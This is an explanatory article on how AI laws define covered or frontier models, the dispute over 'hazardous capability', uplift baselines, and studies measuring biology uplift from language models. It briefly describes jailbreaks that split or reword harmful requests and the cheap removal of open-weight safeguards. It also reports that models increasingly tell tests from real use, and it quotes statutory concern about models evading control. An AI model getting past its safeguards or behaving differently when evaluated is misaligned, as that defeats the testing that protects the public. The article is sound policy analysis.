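# Hazardous Capabilities and the Legal Definition of Covered AI Models

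## What a covered model is and why the law needs a line

A covered model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that falls within the scope of a law. A California bill of 2024 used that phrase. Other legal texts have their own names for roughly the same category: "frontier model" in the statute California passed in 2025, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, and "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. These categories include only a small number of very capable models that legislators fear could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The companies that develop these models owe duties that other companies do not, so each law has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers have drawn the line by the amount of computation that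 went into a model, by the size of the company behind it, and by what the model can do. People disagree about whether a definition based on capabilities can work at all.

### Models, training and use

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment of a word at a time. The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight or parameter. Large models have many billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

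*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. In post-training, developers refine it with smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

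When someone puts a question to a trained model, the model processes the text using weights that training has already set. This step is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but how the model is run affects what it can do. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have more computing time for those steps. Developers also connect models to web browsers, memory and other software, which turns a model into an agent that can carry out a task with little supervision. The same weights can therefore look strong or weak depending on the set-up. Testers call the work of bringing out a model's full ability elicitation.

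Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to counting how often the beads of an abacus move. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have regulated computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and take longer. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,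 Risks, and Safeguards*.

Most current laws base at least part of their line on training compute, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable and a developer can count operations far more easily than it can measure how capable a model is. Lawmakers also choose which computation counts towards the total. California's current statute, SB 53, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not list computation at the time of use, though Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to such computation.

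### What a model can do and what its safeguards block

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Safeguards are measures that stop users from reaching some of those capabilities. The two are easy to confuse because a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gets a refusal can't tell from the refusal whether the system could have helped.

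Suppose a model has learned a good deal of practical virology from textbooks and papers. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous questions, add separate programs that filter questions and answers, and find and close suspicious accounts. None of this removes the virology from the weights. Jailbreakers, people who look for ways past such safeguards, have found that rewording a request or splitting a harmful task into smaller steps sometimes works. These attacks have become harder, and companies now stack several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that users can still sometimes get through.

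A developer's ability to prevent misuse depends on who holds the model's weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so every request passes through their filters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Users who run the model on their own computers can avoid the company's filters without risking an account, and can train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them. Some researchers therefore try to remove the hazardous ability itself, either by filtering hazardous material out of the training data or by making a finished model "unlearn" it. Careful data filtering has shown some promise for open-weight models, but the effects of current unlearning methods often do not last.

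Executive Order 14110 addressed this distinction directly. Its definition, quoted in the Institute for Law & AI paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, counted a model as dual-use even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against the unsafe uses. That is a sensible rule if the purpose is to find out which models need safeguards. It also affects what counts as evidence, because a model that refuses every dangerous question may still have a serious hazardous capability. A jailbreak that gets a weak model to talk about weapons shows that the safeguard failed, but not that the model can provide useful information about them.

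### Which abilities count as hazardous

A hazardous capability is an ability that could enable mass casualties or comparably grave damage. California's SB 53, as reproduced in the online archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

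SB 1047 had a similar list. It counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious or violent felonies by a model acting on its own, only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The executive order had no casualty figure. Its examples were models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use such weapons, that enable powerful cyber operations by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or that escape human oversight through deception.

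Most harm people do with AI today falls outside these lists. Scams, discriminatory decisions and fake intimate images can ruin lives, but they do not require an especially advanced model. Sexton points out that legislators can address them through laws aimed at the perpetrator, such as the federal Take It Down Act on intimate imagery.

Under SB 53, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. For example, a chatbot that repeats an encyclopaedia's entry on anthrax makes the reader no more dangerous. The exclusion rests on a comparison between what a would-be attacker could do without the model, which is the baseline, and what the same person could do with it. The improvement over the baseline is the model's uplift.

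The comparison is needed because a model has no separate "weapons" part that an inspector could find. A model that writes working software can help write malicious software, and one that summarises scientific literature well might help someone plan an attack. Hazardous capability is mostly a high level of useful capability available to people who would misuse it, so it comes in degrees. Companies already have to judge the degree. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

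### Why the law has to sort models

A law could in principle avoid the problem by applying to every AI model, but legislators do not want this because the duties are heavy. SB 1047, in the form that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in June 2024, would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol and the means to shut a covered model down before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Applying these duties to a university group with a small translation model would have been absurd.

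Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, and its successor, SB 53, is less demanding. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of SB 53, called the approach "very light-touch" and said it relies mainly on transparency. The largest developers must still publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must summarise the results of those assessments when they release a new model. Developers of covered models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

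*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without some way to tell whether a given product belongs in that category. When the definition is vague, cautious companies spend money on duties they do not have, others break the law without knowing it, and courts have to resolve the disputes.

A clear line can still be set too low, which burdens harmless models and floods the regulator with paperwork, or too high, which lets a dangerous model be released without anyone having a legal duty to test it. The California legislature acknowledged both problems in the findings at the start of SB 53. It aimed to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but it conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic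 risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. The harm from a line set too high can be harder to undo, because a legislature can lift a needless duty the following year, but nobody can take back an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it.

The right place for the line also changes over time. In 2024 the Assembly committee's analysis put SB 1047's main threshold, 10^26 operations, at roughly ten times the compute of the most advanced models of the time. The analysis considered it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then a leading model, could cause a critical harm. It added that a later model with the same modest compute might become dangerous as training data and designs improved, and that models at 10^26 might equally turn out to be harmless. An older example is the US export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "supercomputer" by its theoretical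 speed. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and the Institute for Law & AI paper judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

### The dispute over "a hazardous capability"

Legislators worry about what models can do, and computation is only a proxy for that, so a line based on ability seems natural. The Financial Times reported one objection in June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. Asked about a bill concerned with models that have "a hazardous capability", a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny replied, "All [AI models] would fit that criteria."

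SB 1047 used computing power to decide which models it covered. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes, a hazardous capability was something a developer could try to rule out for a model that the bill already covered. But the objection also applies to other bills. If every capable language model has hazardous capabilities, a legislature can't use those capabilities to distinguish among such models, so it must either regulate all of them or find another test.

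Whether Pliny was right depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

Whether models differ in hazardous capability does not depend on how the law defines them. If an old model that runs on a laptop would give a would-be attacker about as much help as the best model of 2026, the objection that all models are hazardous succeeds. If one would give far more help than the other, all models may still be hazardous in the loose sense that all vehicles can kill, but a legislature can treat them differently, just as it can treat lorries differently from bicycles.

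Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure a model's dangerous abilities indirectly, with written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and simulated computer networks, and infer what the model could do in practice. The results depend on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues also warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

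A good laboratory measurement of what a model can do may still make a poor legal test. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Measured ability does badly on the first criterion because testers generally cannot measure what a model can do until it exists. This is a smaller problem for a law that governs the release of models than for one that governs their training.

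## The claim that every capable model is hazardous

Pliny's remark that all AI models would fit the criterion of "a hazardous capability" can mean that any capable model can output dangerous information, that any model will do so once its safeguards fail, or that any model makes grave harm significantly easier than it would otherwise be. Only the third claim, if true, would stop a legislature from using hazardous capability to tell models apart. The first two are close to the truth, but California's SB 1047 did not treat either as enough to make a model hazardous.

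### Information, safeguards and uplift

If "hazardous" means able to supply dangerous information, the claim is almost trivially true, because a model trained on a large part of the public internet has trained on chemistry textbooks and virology papers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accept that open-weight language models can generate accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but add that anyone can find the same information online. They also cite two studies from early 2024, which found that people with a language model had no significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than people with the internet alone. Developers have replaced the models in those studies several times since, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Regardless of those results, dangerous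 information from a model makes an attack easier only if the attacker didn't already have it.

The safeguards reading is also mostly right. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes virtually all safeguards as inadequate or unreliable. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the safeguards on a leading open-weight model could be removed for less than $2.50 and 45 minutes of work. Companies that keep their weights private have improved their defences since then, but in June 2026 Anthropic still suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

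Without safeguards, one model may produce a muddled paraphrase of a textbook, while another may work out why the user's last experiment failed. Judging whether either model is hazardous requires asking how much it helps the user, which is the subject of the uplift reading.

The uplift reading is an empirical claim and could be false. It fails for any model that leaves an attacker about as well placed as before, and it may fail for the best models in some kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine cyberattack scenarios and estimated that the leading AI systems of the time raised total risk above the no-AI baseline in seven of them. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions because the method is new. Still, an increase in seven of nine scenarios, estimated only for leading systems, is not enough to support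 a claim about every model and every grave harm.

### How SB 1047 first defined a hazardous capability

The California Legislature amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024, and several of the amendments changed the answer to Pliny's objection.

In the version of 16 April, the California Legislature defined a hazardous capability as the ability of a covered model to help someone cause certain harms, if these were "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The harms were:

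- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would break the Penal Code if a human did the same;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

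Under the definition, the harm must be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model, so a model is not hazardous merely because it can provide dangerous information. An attacker who could have found a recipe in a library gains little when a chatbot repeats it.

Under a further clause, a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned and otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. The bill defined such "posttraining modification" broadly to include additional training, access to tools or data, combination with other software, and the removal of safeguards. A developer therefore couldn't escape the definition by pointing to its model's refusals. But getting past those refusals wasn't enough to show a hazardous capability, because the model still had to make a listed harm significantly easier.

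The bill's April text was too broad because it set no limit on how much a model could be modified and still count as a derivative of the original. The sceptics had a real argument under that wording, since almost any harmless open-weight model could become a different and dangerous one with enough additional training. Brookings identifies a related, genuine problem in the 16 May version, which let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. On 5 June the California Legislature added a cut-off, so that a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original's training compute no longer counted as a derivative.

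### The duty to rule the capability out

For a model that SB 1047 already covered, hazardous capability decided whether the developer could avoid most of the bill's duties.

Under the version of 20 March, the developer had to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this meant that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications. The developer then had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

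Before training, a developer could only forecast whether a model would qualify, and the bill made this easier by allowing a comparison with another model. In the April version, a covered model qualified if it would score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference model could be either an uncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that had already qualified. The essay *Thoughts on SB 1047* points out that, in principle, only the organisations training the most powerful models would have needed to argue their case from scratch. The comparison makes sense only if models differ in capability and a developer can rank them, which the claim that all models are hazardous leaves out.

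A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it took the required precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. It then had to test the finished model and could make the determination based on the results. According to *Q and A on proposed SB 1047*, a developer that had made an honest mistake could correct it, but had to report the error within 30 days and stop operating the model until it met the duties that applied without the exemption. The bill counted those 30 days from the end of training.

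On 16 April the legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and replaced "shall" with "may". Developers could then accept the full set of duties without first determining whether a model qualified for the exemption.

No version of the bill put a number on the margin for safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* describes two statistical rules that a tester could use. The first requires the average estimate of uplift to fall below the limit, and the second requires the upper end of the confidence interval to do so. In a hypothetical trial, the limit is a doubling of an attacker's success rate, and testers estimate that the model multiplies that rate by 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.8. The model passes under the first rule because 1.6 is below 2, but fails under the second because 2.8 is above it. The bill's phrase about coming close to a hazardous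 capability fits the second, stricter rule better.

Under the stricter rule, a small trial can keep a developer from ruling out hazardous capabilities even in a weak model, because it produces a wide interval. If every model fails such a test, the trials may have been too small. The paper therefore recommends a larger sample when the interval overlaps the limit. It also recommends stricter limits, such as halfway to the level of a human expert, for models whose developers plan to release the weights, because the safeguards on those models are so easy to remove.

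Opponents of SB 1047 argued that no developer could meet its standard. As Brookings recounts, they said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and researchers at the California Institute of Technology called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". They were right that developers could not guarantee this, but by then the bill required less. On 5 June the legislature had replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" and specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

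### From hazardous capability to critical harm

For its hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that removed the exemption. All developers of covered models would have the main duties, and the central question became whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a "critical harm".

The version that both houses of the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept this structure. It defined critical harm as one of the listed harms "caused or materially enabled by" a covered model or a derivative of one. It narrowed the cyberattack item to cases where a model carried out the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it. It also required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard with centuries of precedent. Brookings judged that the change would probably reduce rigour about safety and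 increase legal certainty.

The August text also addressed the information reading explicitly. It excluded from critical harm any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. The earlier comparison had implied this exclusion, but only the new text gave developers a sentence to cite. A free chatbot too small for the bill to cover also counted as a source "other than a covered model", so a covered model's developer was not responsible for repeating information that such a chatbot gave the public.

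Another exclusion applied when attackers combined a covered model with other software. The harm did not count if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause it. For example, an attacker might use a covered model to tidy up the layout of a report while a separate program did the damage. Under a loose uplift reading, the model helped, but the August wording excluded that kind of help.

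The August text was more lenient towards developers on safeguards than the April one. It required the testing procedure to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", but also to address the risks of later modification, which still included removing them. A company that kept its weights private could therefore argue that its filters reduced the risk, but this argument was much weaker for a company that published its weights. The safeguards reading fails under this wording too, since a jailbreak still has to lead to a material contribution to a grave harm, but the result depends on how the developer releases the model as well as on what the model can do.

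The redrafting did lose the explicit comparison in "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" when it substituted "materially enabled." Suppose an attacker uses one covered model when a competitor's would have served equally well. A prosecutor could say that the first model materially enabled the attack, and its developer could reply that the attack would have happened anyway. The August text did not define "materially enabled," so a court would have had to choose the baseline for comparison.

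### An example with invented numbers

The choice of baseline can reverse the answer even when the models stay the same. In an invented example, a certain kind of attacker has a 1 percent chance of success with no AI and a 3 percent chance with the models already available. Two developers then finish new models. Model A would raise the chance to 3.1 percent, and model B to 12 percent.

| What the attacker has | Chance of success | Compared with no AI | Compared with available models |
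|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 1 | – |
| Models already available | 3% | 3 | 1 |
| Model A | 3.1% | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| Model B | 12% | 12 | 4 |

If "significantly" means at least a doubling, both new models are hazardous when the baseline is no AI, but only B is when the baseline is the models already available. The uplift reading is therefore correct about these two models only when the baseline is no AI.

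Researchers use both baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without any language models. It estimates this from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, then estimates the marginal risk that language models add. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists and prominent sceptics of model-level regulation, instead define marginal risk relative to both existing models and non-AI technologies. Anthropic made this kind of argument in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were back with a new filter by 1 July.

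Both baselines have problems. Model A counts as hazardous when compared with having no AI, although withholding it would barely change what attackers can do. As models improve, more and more of them would count as hazardous under this baseline, including ones that add nothing to what everyone already has. If new models are instead compared with those already available, every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls this a "slippery slope" and warns that it could easily lead to exponential growth in the total risk. In the invented example, if each new model is allowed to triple the success rate of the one before it, three releases in a row could multiply the original rate by 27.

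The paper especially criticizes developers who justify an open-weight release by comparing it with an earlier one. A company can lower the baseline again by withdrawing a model that it runs on its own servers, but published weights stay in the baseline permanently. The paper still sees some value in comparing a new model with other models, but objects to making that the only comparison.

### What "without access to a covered model" removes

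SB 1047's early wording used neither of these baselines exactly. Applying the phrase "without access to a covered model" means imagining a world without covered models but with everything else, including libraries, search engines and every AI model that the bill did not cover.

This was very close to the actual situation in spring 2024. The compute limit was far above the models then in use, so those models stayed in the baseline. If they are the source of the 3 percent in the example, model A multiplies success by 1.03 and model B by 4, and the bill would have treated only B as hazardous.

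A few years later, the available models might themselves be covered, and the phrase would then remove them all from the baseline at once. If the uncovered models give an attacker no help, the baseline falls to 1 percent and model A's ratio rises from 1.03 to 3.1, even though model A has not changed.

Removing all covered models from the baseline together closes a loophole. Suppose that five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month. If each company may count the other four models in its baseline, none of the five adds any danger, and no company is responsible for the large increase they cause together. However, removing them together also catches a latecomer like model A.

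The amendment of 5 June tried to separate these cases. The comparison became one with a world without any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". Covered models that a developer could show to be safe would stay in the baseline, and only the others would disappear. This sounds like a modest repair, but its effect depends heavily on what "significantly" means, which the bill never specified. Suppose that the available models are covered and raise success from 1 to 3 percent:

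- If a doubling is significant, they do not qualify for the exemption. They drop out of the baseline, and both A and B are hazardous.
- If only a fivefold increase is significant, they do qualify and stay in. Model B now multiplies success by 4 and passes, although it makes success twelve times as likely as it would be with no AI. Only the margin for safety might still catch it.

The same amendment also allowed the baseline to rise over time. The April text had also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. No uncovered model could perform much better than that, so the baseline stayed roughly steady. The June text dropped this performance test, so as training methods improved, models below the compute limit could become more capable and remain uncovered, which would raise the baseline. A legislature that wants a stable baseline could tie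 the comparison to a date, for example by using the tools available to the public on 1 January of a given year.

### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the best-developed argument against looking for danger in the model. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

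The argument about biology is much the same. The information is already online, and the hard parts of an attack come later: obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the agent. AI might help with those steps, but most of the questions an attacker would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. To be certain never to help, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Truthfulness doesn't prevent disinformation either, since an attacker can have the model summarise real news stories accurately and add the misleading context separately.

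They conclude that testing shouldn't aim to find out whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". They would put defences mainly where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think developers are the wrong people to look for the worst uses. A company that builds the most powerful attack tool it can around its own model may discover a danger it can't fix, and would then have to either release the model knowing of the danger or not release it at all. This gives developers a reason not to look. The criticism applies to SB 1047's early text, under which the developer itself decided whether its model qualified for the exemption.

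Kapoor and colleagues developed a method for making a proper comparison. It assesses marginal risk, which is the risk that open-weight models add beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. An analyst first identifies the threat and the attacker, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models. The analyst next presents evidence that such models add risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When the researchers applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies could not, on their own, show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong.

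They also tried the method on two threats. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low, because attackers had long had other automated tools and defenders could use the same models. For fake intimate images, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable, because users could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone or a laptop, and there were already real victims. The judgement about vulnerabilities concerned the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to those of 2026. The difference between the two results does not support the view that everything is equally hazardous.

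### Degrees of help

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the wider system or its use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This modest reply is enough for defining covered models. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly arguing about where to put defences. Lawmakers can accept their answer and still need to decide which developers should report dangerous abilities, so that email providers, hospitals and laboratories can prepare.

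Their own proposal for testing depends on such differences. They want testers to track what the most advanced models newly allow attackers to do, and to warn early if, for instance, AI becomes able to automate a complex cyberattack from the first research on the victim to hiding the traces. If every model were equally hazardous, testers would have nothing to warn about. "Always yes" is a good answer to whether someone can misuse a model at all, but it leaves open how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it.

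In the invented example, changing the baseline does not change the ranking. Compared with no AI, model B's ratio is 12 and model A's is 3.1. Compared with the available models, the ratios are 4 and 1.03. B's ratio is about 3.9 times A's in both cases, because changing the baseline divides both numbers by the same amount. People who disagree about whether A is hazardous can still agree that B is more hazardous, because they need a baseline only to set the threshold for calling a model hazardous.

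The sceptics are right that context limits such a ranking. Success rates would change if defences improved, and the order can differ from one harm to another, since a model that is excellent at finding software flaws may be mediocre at virology. The order can also differ between attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no uniform pattern in whether AI helped low-skill or high-skill attackers more. A novice's chance of success might rise from almost zero to a small one, which is an enormous relative increase, while an expert's already good chance rises by a few percentage points. SB 1047's early definition required that a harm be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, but it did not specify which attackers' difficulty counted.

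## Differences between models in biology and chemistry

If one model helps an attacker far more than another, as model B did in the invented example, the difference should be measurable. Researchers have looked for such differences mainly in biology, and far less in chemistry. The biology studies have used written questions, planning exercises and, in one large trial, laboratory work by novices.

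### The first controlled studies

In January 2024, two studies compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at RAND, an American research institute, had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64, where researchers usually want a value below 0.05).

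The two models RAND tested did not clearly differ either. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56 below, but neither difference was significant. With four teams per condition, only a very large difference could have been significant. The first model also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google, so its result reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge. An extra team of skilled jailbreakers produced the best plan, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to the team's careful reading of the academic literature.

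OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of a single model, GPT-4, with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, half had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Accuracy scores, out of 10, were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the two studies as conclusive. They are reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform attack planning, but they provide almost no evidence about how models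 differ from one another.

### Written tests

The easiest way to compare models is to give them all the same test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that precedes or is closely related to hazardous knowledge. The benchmark's main purpose was to give unlearning research a target. A good unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score without lowering its other scores.

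WMDP is now a poor way to rank strong models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed testing by eight developers and found that models had overtaken human experts on most public biology benchmarks since early 2023 and were approaching perfect scores. They also thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. A model can even do fairly well on WMDP without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing.

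The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025, is harder. Its questions, which often include an image, are about fixing problems in virology experiments and focus on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. In its strictest format, a model must select all the true statements in a list and none of the false ones. With four statements, random guessing succeeds one time in 16. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original VCT study outperformed 94 percent of the experts.

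In May 2025, Anthropic reported VCT results for three of its models. Claude Opus 4 did slightly better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than both, but all three beat the experts. Anthropic therefore considered the test saturated. A month later, Ho and Berg wrote that VCT was the only one of the three most common benchmarks that was not largely saturated. Both judgements can be true because VCT could no longer show that a leading model was below expert level, but it could still rank models above that level.

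Models still had room to improve on VCT in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on the text-only part of the test, where experts score 21.1 percent. Beam tied for third place with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 52 percent, about two and a half times the experts' score.

Chemistry has no comparable set of results. WMDP has 408 chemistry questions by Ho and Berg's count, and the questions test knowledge rather than practical skill. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own on its May 2025 models because it prioritized biology, and instead drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. There is very little public evidence that one current model is more dangerous than another in chemistry.

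### What novices gain from a model

An exam measures how well a model answers questions, but uplift also depends on whether a person can use the answers. Zhang and colleagues gave questions from eight biology benchmarks to 57 novices. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds and worked on coding and design tasks, either with models or without them throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4.

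Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two percentages. On VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, which was higher than the experts' score.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, while novices using models scored 25.3 percent. Many of the novices evidently didn't know when to trust an answer or how to get a better one.

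Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether models also help with physical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate safety filters that normally screen conversations. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless stand-in and received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

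The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant (p = 0.759). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters.

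The trial was too small because the work was much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they saw, even ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant.

There were some smaller signs that the models helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of people without them (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

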